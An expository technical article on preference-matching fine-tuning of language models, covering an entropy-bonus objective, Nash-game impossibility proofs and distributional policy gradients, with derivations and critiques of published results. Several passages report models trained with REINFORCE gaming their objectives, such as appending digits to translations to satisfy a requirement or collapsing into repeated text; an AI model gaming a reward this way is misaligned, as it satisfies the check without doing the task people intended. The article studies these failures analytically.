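This raises people's choice probabilities to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to sum to 1. With three answers that people choose 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the effect is large:

| Weight on entropy | Resulting shares (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 78 / 20 / 2 |
| 1 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| 2 | 47 / 33 / 19 |
| Very large | 33 / 33 / 33 |

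Xiao and colleagues say the objective needs no tuning, unlike earlier entropy bonuses. That is true only if the rewards are on the right scale. In their experiments, they divided the learned reward by a number $\beta$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, which has the same effect on the optimum as weighting the entropy by $\beta$. A developer who wants the real proportions would first have to check the reward model's predicted percentages against people's actual choices.

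### Failure on real text

Xiao and colleagues first applied the objective directly to OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, two open models from Meta with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They measured the damage to the text with perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 7 is roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among seven tokens at each step. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344 with the matching objective and about 7 with standard KL-penalized training.

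Llama-2-7B's perplexity was only modestly higher than with standard training (7.15 against 5.48), but its output could be unreadable. When the researchers asked this model why birds migrate south for the winter, it wrote the same sentence about the climate twice and then "thank" hundreds of times.

The likely cause is the number of meaningless strings in the softmax target. If a prompt has one good answer and a million meaningless strings that each score 10 points below it, together the strings have $10^6 \times e^{-10} \approx 45$ times the good answer's probability, or about 98% of the total. To limit their share to half, the reward model would have to score them $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ points below the good answer. The required gap grows with the length of the text. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so for strings of 256 tokens the gap would need to be $256 \times \ln 50{,}272$,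 or about 2,800 points. By comparison, a 90% preference between two responses corresponds to a gap of 2.2.

The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ for moving away from a uniform distribution over all $k$ possible strings, since the two differ only by the constant $\log k$. Switching from the standard objective to this one therefore replaces a fluent reference model with one that gives every string the same probability.

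The bonus also rewards length. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so each token the policy is uncertain about adds to the bonus. If the policy's entropy is about 1 per token, a response 100 tokens longer gets about 100 extra points. No plausible difference in reward between two readable answers is close to that large, so the policy gains far more by writing longer responses than by writing ones people like.

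### Restricting the match to likely responses

The solution was to require a match only on a set $\mathcal{M}(x)$ of meaningful responses to the prompt. Ideally every other response would have a probability of zero, but enforcing this would add an enormous number of constraints to the problem, so a penalty replaces them. For responses outside the set, the added term is $-\log(\pi(y|x)/\epsilon)$ instead of $-\log \pi(y|x)$, which discourages them more strongly the smaller $\epsilon$ is.

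To decide which responses are meaningful, they used the reference model. A response is in the set if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \ge \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A tiny $\epsilon$ would make training harder, so they set it to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The conditional objective then maximizes the average of

$$\begin{cases} r(x,y) - \log \pi(y|x) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \ge \alpha, \\[4pt] r(x,y) - \log \dfrac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

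Likely responses get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp r(x,y)$ if it is in the likely set and to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp r(x,y)$ if it is not. Xiao and colleagues prove that, within the set, the policy's proportions equal the Plackett–Luce choice probabilities. This holds for any threshold or other way of choosing the set. The theorem doesn't determine how much of the total probability the set receives.

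They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are very high for the probability of a whole response. At most ten responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more. A 100-token response would need an average token probability of about 98% to reach 0.1. If the average is 50%, which is generous for open-ended text, the response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. So for long answers the set would nearly always be empty, the objective would be the same as standard training, and the guarantee would not apply to any response.

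The results changed a great deal with the threshold, however, so the code probably applied it to individual tokens. The paper states the rule only for whole responses, but it notes that standard training computes the KL penalty at each token. If the conditional version worked in the same way, the penalty drops the reference model's probability for common tokens and keeps it for rare ones. Repeating the earlier rearrangement with this penalty gives the target

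$$p(y|x) \propto \exp\left(r(x,y)\right) \prod_{t:\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t) < \alpha} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is the reference model's probability for it, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product is 1 for a response made up entirely of common tokens. Two such responses appear in the proportions that people prefer. Most pairs of long responses contain different rare tokens, and the reference model's bias then remains.

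Suppose people are split 51/49 between coffee and tea, the answer depends on a single token, and the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to coffee and 0.35 to tea. With a threshold of 0.3, both tokens count as common and tea gets its correct 49%, compared with 36% under standard training. If the reference model's probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.05, with a threshold of 0.1, coffee counts as common and its factor rises from 0.9 to 1, but tea keeps its factor of 0.05. Tea's share is then 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from standard training. The method helps with answers that the reference model already gives fairly often, but it can make rare answers even rarer than standard training would.

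A per-token threshold still rewards length. If the reference model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.3, both count as 1, so the total weight of the text that follows doubles. Responses with many such steps gain weight at each one. In their discussion of limitations, Xiao and colleagues call this use of the reference model to judge naturalness somewhat arbitrary.

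### The experiments

The researchers trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on full-hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), 40% to fit the reward model, and 40% for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Each reward model had the same architecture as the language model, apart from its final layer.

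To measure the match, they generated two responses to each test prompt and compared how the policy and the reward model divide probability between them:

$$p_{\text{policy}}(y_1) = \frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_1|x) + \pi(y_2|x)}, \qquad p_{\text{reward}}(y_1) = \frac{\exp r_1}{\exp r_1 + \exp r_2}.$$

The preference-matching divergence is $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{policy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{reward}})$ averaged over the prompts. It is zero if the two distributions agree on every pair. In this table, "standard" means KL-penalized training, and the other rows use the conditional objective.

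| Model and $\beta$ | Objective | Divergence | Mean length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| | $\alpha = 0.3$ | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | Standard | 1.53 | 131 | 5.48 | 0.92 |
| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.33 | 256 | 6.17 | 0.90 |
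| OPT-1.3B, 1 | Standard | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The conditional objective had a lower divergence than standard training in all 18 combinations of model, $\beta$ and threshold. Xiao and colleagues summarize the reductions as 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). They recommend a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 as the best compromise between divergence and perplexity.

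Those two figures come from different values of $\beta$. The Llama-2-7B figure is from $\beta = 1$, the value the theory requires, and the OPT-1.3B figure is from $\beta = 0.1$. OPT-1.3B improves by 24% at $\beta = 1$, and Llama-2-7B improves by at most 13% at $\beta = 0.1$. The value of $\beta$ also changes the target, because the researchers used the rescaled reward for both training and evaluation. Dividing the reward by 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, which turns a 60% preference into 98%. Unless the original reward model badly understated people's preferences, the 41% improvement brings OPT-1.3B closer to a target that gives almost no weight to a 40% minority.

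The models also wrote much longer responses. On Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$ and a threshold of 0.3, the mean length rose from 108 tokens under standard training to 254 under the conditional objective, while the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The fall is surprising because the objective is built around entropy, and the researchers suggest that the model concentrates on responses above the threshold. The reported numbers must be averages per token, since the entropy of a whole response of this length would be in the hundreds. Multiplying them by the mean length gives a total entropy of roughly 113 for standard training and 201 for the conditional objective. The total rose because the responses were longer, even though each token became more predictable.

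A per-token threshold would produce this combination. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and divides the other 0.3 among many rare tokens, a threshold of 0.5 raises the common token's factor to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The common token's share of the total rises from 70% to 77%, so the policy is less varied at that step than the reference model.

Perplexity rose as entropy fell, reaching 10.73 at the lowest threshold, where entropy was only 0.56. If both were measured on the model's own responses, an entropy of 0.56 per token would normally correspond to a perplexity of about $e^{0.56}$, or 1.8, so the researchers probably measured perplexity on the responses in the test data. In that case, the model became more certain of its own text but worse at predicting the text in the dataset.

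### How close is a divergence of 1.57?

If the reward model rates two responses 50/50 and the policy always gives the same one, the divergence for that pair is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. This is well under 1.57, even though the policy completely fails to represent half the preferences. A policy would average 1.57 if, on every prompt, it put all its probability on one response that the reward model gave a 21% share. For the 2.23 of standard training, that share would be 11%.

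An even simpler comparison is a policy that ignores the reward model and always treats the two responses as equally likely. If the reward model's shares for one response were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy would average 0.31. The actual shares were not spread perfectly evenly, but both trained Llama-2-7B models are so far above this figure that neither matches the reward model. The best OPT-1.3B result, 0.68, is about what a policy would get if it always gave the same one of two equally rated responses.

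Length probably accounts for much of the remaining divergence. The researchers noted that the reference model usually gives a longer response a far lower probability, so a policy's share for one of two responses tends to be close to 0 or 1 regardless of which one people prefer. Length may also explain part of the improvement. Mean lengths of 254 to 257 tokens, in runs that differed in most other ways, suggest that responses were hitting a limit of about 256. Two responses that reach the limit have the same length, so their probabilities have one less reason to differ. The divergence could then fall even if the policy had learned nothing about preferences.

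Some failures don't affect a pairwise measure. Suppose people choose coffee, tea and water 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the policy suggests coffee 62.5% of the time, tea 37.5% and water never. If the pairs come from the policy's own responses, none of them will include water. Coffee and tea are in the correct ratio of 5 to 3, so the divergence is zero even though the policy never suggests water.

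The measure also compares individual strings, so a policy can get a perfect score even if one answer has too large a share because it can be worded in more ways than the others. The reward model supplies both the training signal and the standard of comparison, so the score doesn't reflect the reward model's errors about people's preferences.

### Nash objectives can't match preferences

The two-policy game of Nash learning from human feedback might seem to offer a way around the reward model, especially since the developer can change its payoff. If $P(y \text{ over } y')$ is the share of people who prefer the policy's response $y$ to the opponent's response $y'$, the general form is

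$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \pi'}\left[\Psi\left(P(y \text{ over } y')\right)\right],$$

where $\Psi$ is any function of the preference. The original method uses the preference itself, $\Psi(t) = t$. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that no smooth $\Psi$ makes the preference-matching policy the unique solution for every set of preferences. Xiao is among the authors.

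The original method tends to put all the probability on a response that beats every other by majority vote, and many other payoffs have the same effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats every other in this way. Shi and colleagues show that the policy gives only that response if the payoff for a majority win is at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for a majority loss is lower than for a tie.

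The proof for general payoffs starts with a target distribution $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that gives each of $n$ responses positive probability. Let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff when the policy gives response $i$ and the opponent gives response $j$. The theorem assumes that $a_{ii}$ is a fixed constant $C$ and that, for $i \neq j$, $a_{ij} = f(p_i/p_j)$ for some smooth function $f$ that doesn't depend on $n$ or on the target. Bradley–Terry preferences depend only on this ratio, so every smooth $\Psi$ fits the assumption. Developers rarely know the partition function or the number of possible responses, and payoffs of this form require neither.

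For the target to be the only solution, the opponent must be indifferent among all its responses when the policy plays the target. If the opponent's best strategy left out even one response, there would be too few equations to determine the policy, and other solutions would exist. The opponent's expected result is therefore the same for every $j$:

$$C p_j + \sum_{i \ne j} p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right) = t.$$

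Now move a tiny amount of probability from response 2 to response 1, leaving the others alone. The equations for $j = 3$ and $j = 4$ must still agree with each other. Writing $h(u) = f(u) + u f'(u)$, which is the derivative of $u f(u)$, this requires

$$h\!\left(\frac{p_1}{p_3}\right) - h\!\left(\frac{p_2}{p_3}\right) = h\!\left(\frac{p_1}{p_4}\right) - h\!\left(\frac{p_2}{p_4}\right).$$

The same must be true for every target, so the difference $h(x/p_3) - h(x/p_4)$ can't depend on $x$. The only smooth functions with this property are a constant plus a multiple of $\log u$. Shi and colleagues rule out the logarithm by letting $u$ approach zero, which assumes $h$ stays bounded there. Substituting the logarithm into the equation for the opponent's result rules it out without that assumption, because the substitution leaves a multiple of $\log p_j$, which differs between responses.

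So $h$ is constant, and integrating it gives $f(u) = A/u + B$ for some constants $A$ and $B$. With this $f$, the opponent's expected result is

$$B + \left(C + (n-1)A - B\right)p_j.$$

This is the same for every $j$ only if $B = C + (n-1)A$. Since $f$ can't depend on $n$, $A$ must be zero and $B$ must equal $C$. Every payoff in the game is then $C$, so every policy is a solution, which contradicts the requirement that the target be the only solution.

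The assumption about $n$ is essential. A game whose payoff is $-p_j/p_i$ when the responses differ and $n - 1$ when they are the same has the target as its solution. But the developer would need to know $n$, the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous but non-smooth payoff could work.

Their theorem also leaves out the penalties that developers normally add. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and its successors keep both players close to the reference model, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes the payoff used in practice as

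$$P(y \text{ over } y') - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over the two players' responses, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Shi and colleagues suggest that changing this penalty might make preference matching possible.

Under the Bradley–Terry model it does, if the payoff is the log odds of the preference, $\Psi(t) = \log(t/(1-t))$. The log odds equal $r(y) - r(y')$. Replacing each player's KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1 gives

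$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + H(\pi)\right) - \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] + H(\pi')\right).$$

The policy controls only the first bracket, which is the objective that Xiao and colleagues derived. Its best choice is therefore the softmax, whatever the opponent does. The game is now two separate copies of the same problem, and it has the same difficulty with meaningless strings. Shi and colleagues note that researchers have not yet defined a preference-matching policy for preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

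## Training toward an explicit target with distributional policy gradients

The entropy-term objective has only one possible target, the softmax of the reward. Distributional policy gradients (DPG) can train a policy toward any target for which the developer can compute a non-negative score $P(y)$. One round of training has five steps:

1. Sample a batch of responses from the policy.
2. Compute each response's score $P(y)$ and its probability $\pi(y)$ under the policy.
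3. Divide the first by the second to get the response's weight, $P(y)/\pi(y)$.
4. Average the weights to estimate the partition function $Z$.
5. Adjust the policy to make each response more likely, in proportion to its weight divided by $Z$. Then start again with new samples.

Suppose the target scores are 51 for coffee and 49 for tea, so that $Z = 100$, and the policy suggests coffee 99% of the time. In a typical batch of 100 responses, 99 suggest coffee, each with a weight of $51/0.99 \approx 51.5$, and one suggests tea, with a weight of $49/0.01 = 4{,}900$. The average weight is 100, the correct value of $Z$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the coffee responses a total weight of 51 and the single tea response a weight of 49. The update is therefore the same as supervised training on 51 responses that suggest coffee and 49 that suggest tea.

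### The forward-KL gradient

Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to them. The forward KL divergence from the target $p = P/Z$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y p(y) \log p(y) - \sum_y p(y) \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

Only the second sum depends on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\sum_y p(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

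This is an average over responses drawn from the target, which the developer can't sample. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta(y)$ turns it into an average over responses drawn from the policy:

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. It also gives the estimate of the partition function, from $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

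$$Z = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{P(y_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_i)}.$$

The ordinary policy gradient, which increases the average of a reward $R(y)$, has almost the same form:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

| | Policy gradient | DPG |
|---|---|---|
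| Weight on each sample | $R(y)$ | $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ |
| Effect on the weight when a response becomes more common | None | It falls |
| Average weight | Rises during training | $Z$ for every policy |
| Optimum in the coffee and tea example | 100/0 | 51/49 |

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the average DPG weight is always $Z$, so the weight cannot be treated as a reward to maximize. The gradient of that average is the sum of the DPG update and a second term, which arises because the weight itself depends on $\theta$. The two terms cancel, and DPG uses only the first. A KL-penalized reward also depends on the policy's own probabilities, but the corresponding term averages to zero, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle the KL penalty.

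### Sampling from a fixed proposal

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman introduced DPG in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019). They tested it on strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a particular pattern. They first fitted an energy-based target to example strings, then trained a small recurrent network toward it.

Sampling from the policy worked badly. Training had difficulty converging, which the researchers attribute partly to the constant change in the distribution they were sampling from. Their solution was to draw samples from a separate proposal distribution $q$ and hold it fixed for a while:

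$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The proposal $q$ starts as a copy of the initial model. Whenever the policy predicts held-out data better than $q$ does, the developer replaces $q$ with the current policy.

These strings were simple enough for the researchers to sample from the target directly, so they could compare DPG with supervised training on real target samples. DPG's cross-entropy on test strings (the average negative log probability, where lower is better) was 0.4% to 1.9% higher than supervised training's. It was within 1% of the theoretical minimum with 20,000 example strings, but 18% above it with 500. Supervised training did about as badly with 500, so the gap probably came from the fitted target. DPG therefore works well when the target is simple and the proposal is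 reasonably close to it.

Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. They had no held-out data from the target, so they estimated forward KL from the weighted samples and replaced the proposal $q$ with the policy whenever the policy was closer to the target. They tested this change on three words that appear in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 texts. Updating the proposal made training converge faster than leaving it fixed, and the advantage was larger for rarer words.

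### Fitting the coefficient for a stated average

For a target with a stated average, such as mentioning women in half of all texts, Khalifa and colleagues have to find the coefficient $\lambda$ in $\exp(\lambda \phi(y))$ before they train the policy, where $\phi(y)$ is 1 for texts with the feature and 0 for the rest. They draw $N$ texts from the reference model and estimate the share with the feature under the target:

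$$\hat{\mu}(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(y_i) \exp(\lambda \phi(y_i))}{\sum_{i=1}^N \exp(\lambda \phi(y_i))}.$$

The same samples work for every value of $\lambda$, so a developer can adjust it until $\hat{\mu}(\lambda)$ reaches the goal without generating more text.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts from the reference model have the feature and the goal is 50%. The estimated share with the feature under the target distribution is $100 e^\lambda / (100 e^\lambda + 900)$. This equals 0.5 when $e^\lambda = 9$, because the 100 texts then have the same total weight as the other 900. The coefficient $\lambda$ is therefore $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

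Sampling error carries over to the target. If the true share is 10% but only 80 of the 1,000 sampled texts have the feature, the factor is $920/80 = 11.5$ and the target's real share is 56%. Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples, which makes this error small. With several features, they fit all the coefficients together because one text can have more than one feature.

Their stopping rule was less precise. They stopped adjusting the coefficients once the squared error, summed over the features, fell below 0.01. With one feature, this allows an error of up to ten percentage points, so a goal of 50% could produce a target of about 40%.

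### Constraint satisfaction and diversity

Khalifa and colleagues first tested requirements that every text had to meet. They trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) on 17 of these: nine single words, four word lists, and four classifiers for sentiment or clickbait. They compared DPG with three reward-maximizing methods. Two used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, one with the requirement as the reward and the other with the target score $P(y)$. The third used PPO with a KL penalty.

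REINFORCE with the requirement as its reward met the requirement soonest, but its text degenerated into phrases such as "quality performance performance performance." REINFORCE with the target score $P(y)$ as its reward maximizes $P(y)$, which gives very different results from sampling in proportion to it. For the "very positive" classifier, all 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. PPO with a KL penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times. Each DPG sample listed in the paper appeared once.

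Across the 17 experiments, DPG stayed closest to the original model and had the best overall diversity. PPO met the requirements slightly more often. DPG's average rate of meeting them was still below 100% when training ended, though it was rising. In a separate test, models trained for positive sentiment continued each of five short openings 100 times. The classifier rated 56% of DPG's continuations as positive, against 52% for Plug and Play, which steers GPT-2 during generation. DPG's text also had a lower perplexity under GPT-2 (13.5 against 29.3).

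The experiments on proportions are more relevant to preference matching. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 19% of biographies on English Wikipedia are about women, but only about 7% of those the model generated were. The researchers used a simple rule based on pronouns to identify biographies of women, and lists of words to identify professions.

| Experiment | Feature | Before (%) | After (%) | Goal (%) |
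|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 7.4 | 36.7 | 50 |
| Professions | Science | 1.5 | 20.1 | 40 |
| | Art | 10.9 | 31.6 | 40 |
| | Sports | 19.5 | 11.9 | 10 |
| | Business | 10.9 | 10.2 | 10 |
| Gender and science | Women | 7.4 | 28.8 | 50 |
| | Science | 1.2 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Gender and sports | Women | 7.4 | 31.9 | 50 |
| | Sports | 17.5 | 92.9 | 100 |

The share of women rose fivefold but ended 13 percentage points short of the 50% goal. Some of this gap could come from the loose stopping rule for $\lambda$ rather than from DPG. The rule can't explain the result for science, which reached only half its goal of 40%. Science was also the rarest feature. Considered alone, raising it from 1.5% to 40% requires multiplying its odds by about 44, compared with 12.5 for raising women from 7.4% to 50%. Goals that needed little change, such as the one for business, were met almost exactly.

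The researchers obtained the original 7% with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens at each step. If they also used it after training, the percentages describe a slightly different distribution from the one DPG was adjusting.

### Subtracting a baseline

In the coffee and tea example, a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none that recommend tea. Every response in such a batch recommends coffee and has a positive weight, so the update makes coffee even more likely. Over many batches, the rare tea responses correct this because their weights are very large, but training is noisy.

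Korbak and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a baseline from every weight, as reinforcement learning algorithms usually do. In reinforcement learning, the usual baseline is the average reward. The equivalent for DPG is the average weight, $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - Z\right) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The average update doesn't change, because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. But in a batch without tea, each coffee response now has a weight of $51.5 - 100 = -48.5$, so the update makes coffee less likely, as it should.

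This works only if the estimate of $Z$ uses more than the current batch. A batch without tea gives an estimate of 51.5, and subtracting that leaves weights of zero. Since $Z$ is the same for every policy, the developer can average the estimates from all of training. Reinforcement learning algorithms have to keep re-estimating the average reward because it changes with the policy.

When samples come from a proposal $q$, the weight with a baseline is $(P(y) - Z \pi_\theta(y))/q(y)$. Its average absolute value, divided by $2Z$, is the total variation distance between the policy and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The training weights can therefore also be used to estimate how closely the policy matches the target.

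The researchers tested the baseline on ten tasks with GPT-2 small. On the task of including the word "amazing," training with the baseline needed 1 million samples to get the word into half of all texts at a batch size of 256, and 4 million at a batch size of 2,048. Without the baseline, training at a batch size of 256 never reached half.

### Forgetting and the KL penalty

KL-penalized reinforcement learning is also a form of distribution matching, as the same paper proves, but the two methods differ in how the developer specifies the target. With a KL penalty, the reward and $\beta$ determine the target, and $\beta$ has no clear meaning as a proportion. With DPG, the developer writes the target first and can require, for example, a 50% share of texts with a given feature, which no reward for a single text can express.

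Korbak and colleagues also compared how much of the original model's behavior was lost under each method, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. On the six tasks where every text had to meet the requirement, REINFORCE moved the model furthest from the original and reduced diversity the most. The KL penalty limited the movement, but diversity still fell and training was unstable. DPG kept the model closer to the original, and adding the baseline kept it closer still and slightly increased the share of texts that met the requirement.

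This comparison somewhat favors DPG because one measure of success was forward KL to the filtered target, which only DPG was designed to approximate. KL-penalized training has a different optimum, in which texts that fail the requirement keep some probability. The researchers also measured forgetting by divergence from the original model and by repetition, rather than by testing whether the model could still do other tasks.

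### A partition function for every prompt

Each of these experiments used a single target distribution that did not depend on a prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extended DPG to prompts. Each prompt $x$ has its own target and partition function $Z(x)$, and training minimizes the forward KL averaged over prompts.

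With a single target, omitting $Z$ from the update only changes the step size, and Khalifa and colleagues omitted it. With many prompts, omitting it weights each prompt in proportion to $Z(x)$, which for a filtered target is the share of the reference model's responses that pass the filter. A prompt on which half the responses pass would count 50 times as much as one on which 1% pass, so training would neglect the prompts that need the most change.

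The researchers therefore draw several responses to each prompt, average their weights to estimate $Z(x)$, and divide by the result. They tested this on three tasks, always with a filtered target:

- **Translation.** T5-small, a small text-to-text model, had to write numbers as digits when translating English into French. The share of translations that did so rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The model trained with REINFORCE met the requirement by adding all the digits to the end of each translation.
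- **Summarization.** T5-small had to mention at least four named people, places or other entities, all of which appeared in the source article. DPG increased both the number of entities and the share found in the source, and the summaries also came closer to human ones. When the researchers used the same $Z$ for every article, the policy began to move away from its target after about 500 epochs.
- **Code.** GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model, had to complete Python functions that would compile. The share rose from about 40% to about 65%, while the length and complexity of the functions stayed about the same. REINFORCE produced shorter functions, which have fewer places for an error.

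Using the same $Z$ for every prompt did much less damage on code than on summaries. The researchers explain that $Z(x)$ varied less between code prompts, so a constant was a better approximation.

### Rare samples and misleading estimates

The difficulty of a target depends mainly on how often the proposal produces texts that are likely under the target. In the example that raises a feature from 10% to 50%, with the reference model as the proposal, the weights divided by $Z$ are 5 for texts with the feature and 0.56 for the others. Both kinds of text are common and neither weight is extreme. Requiring the word "vampire," which appeared in about 9 of every 100,000 GPT-2 texts, gives weights of about 11,000 for texts with the word and 0 for the others. The word would appear about once in every five batches of 2,048 texts, and the other batches would provide no information about how to use it.

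Replacing the proposal during training helps because each improvement makes useful samples more common, but it can't help if the proposal never produces a useful sample. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) speeds up the start of training by prompting the model to meet the requirement, then using DPG from there. Prompting alone lost some of the target's diversity.

Larger batches reduce the variance of the weights but don't remove the problem. Go and colleagues found that DPG with forward KL still did worse than versions that minimized other divergences, even when the target was a model with the same architecture as the policy. The policy's limited capacity therefore can't be the whole explanation.

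With a single target, a poor early estimate of $Z$ does little harm to the updates, because subtracting the wrong constant as a baseline makes them noisier without changing their average. It also doesn't affect the choice between the policy and the old proposal, since the same estimate appears in both divergences. It matters more with many prompts, because an error in $Z(x)$ changes a prompt's influence on training. If none of the responses to a prompt pass the filter, that prompt contributes nothing.

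The most misleading errors are in the estimated distance from the target. If a policy suggests coffee 99.9% of the time when the target is 51% coffee and 49% tea, the true forward KL is 2.69. But there is a 61% chance that 500 responses drawn from this policy include no tea. If they include none, every weight is $51/0.999$, the estimate of $Z$ is about 51 instead of 100, and the estimated forward KL is exactly zero. Averaging $Z$ over earlier proposals makes this less likely, provided that at least one of them produced tea. Otherwise the developer has to look for the missing answer another way, such as by scoring a written list of answers directly.

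Better sampling won't always produce an exact match. Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing," and fine-tuned the model on most of them with supervised training. When the model predicted held-out texts best, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised that share, but by overfitting the examples. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proves that models that write one token at a time can't, in general, match a filtered target exactly. It therefore adds a rejection step, which discards any output that fails the requirement. If 56% of outputs pass and those are in the right proportions, this matches the target exactly and takes about 1.8 attempts per accepted output.

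### Applying DPG to preferences

DPG accepts any scores, but the softmax of the reward over complete responses would be a poor target because the weights $P(y)/\pi(y)$ can vary widely even between equally good responses. Suppose people like two responses equally, and the policy gives them probabilities of $e^{-80}$ and $e^{-100}$, as could easily happen if one is longer. Their scores are the same, so their weights differ by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. Targets that include the reference model avoid this at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same and their probabilities cancel in the weights.

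Fitting coefficients to outcomes is more promising. If the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, multiplying the probability of each tea recommendation by about 8.6 gives the 51/49 split. The developer would need a reliable way to classify responses, and would have to know the right shares and fit separate coefficients for each prompt. In their work on prompts, Korbak and colleagues left targets with stated proportions to future research.

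None of these experiments trained a model to match measured human preferences. The language-model results are also old, mostly from 2020 to 2023, and come from models of about 100 million parameters, although Go and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion. The best evidence on proportions is still the biographies experiment, in which a model trained to write about women in half of its biographies did so in 37% of them. Later work has used DPG for other purposes. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), for example, uses a version of it for formally verified proofs.

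## Choosing the divergence to minimize

DPG minimizes forward KL divergence, but developers can train toward the same target with other divergences. The choice affects which errors remain when the policy does not fully match its target. It also affects how noisy training is, which can matter just as much.

### One gradient for the whole family

Go and colleagues extended DPG to every f-divergence and called the result f-DPG. Each f-divergence comes from a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, applied to the ratio between the policy's probability and the target's:

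$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right).$$

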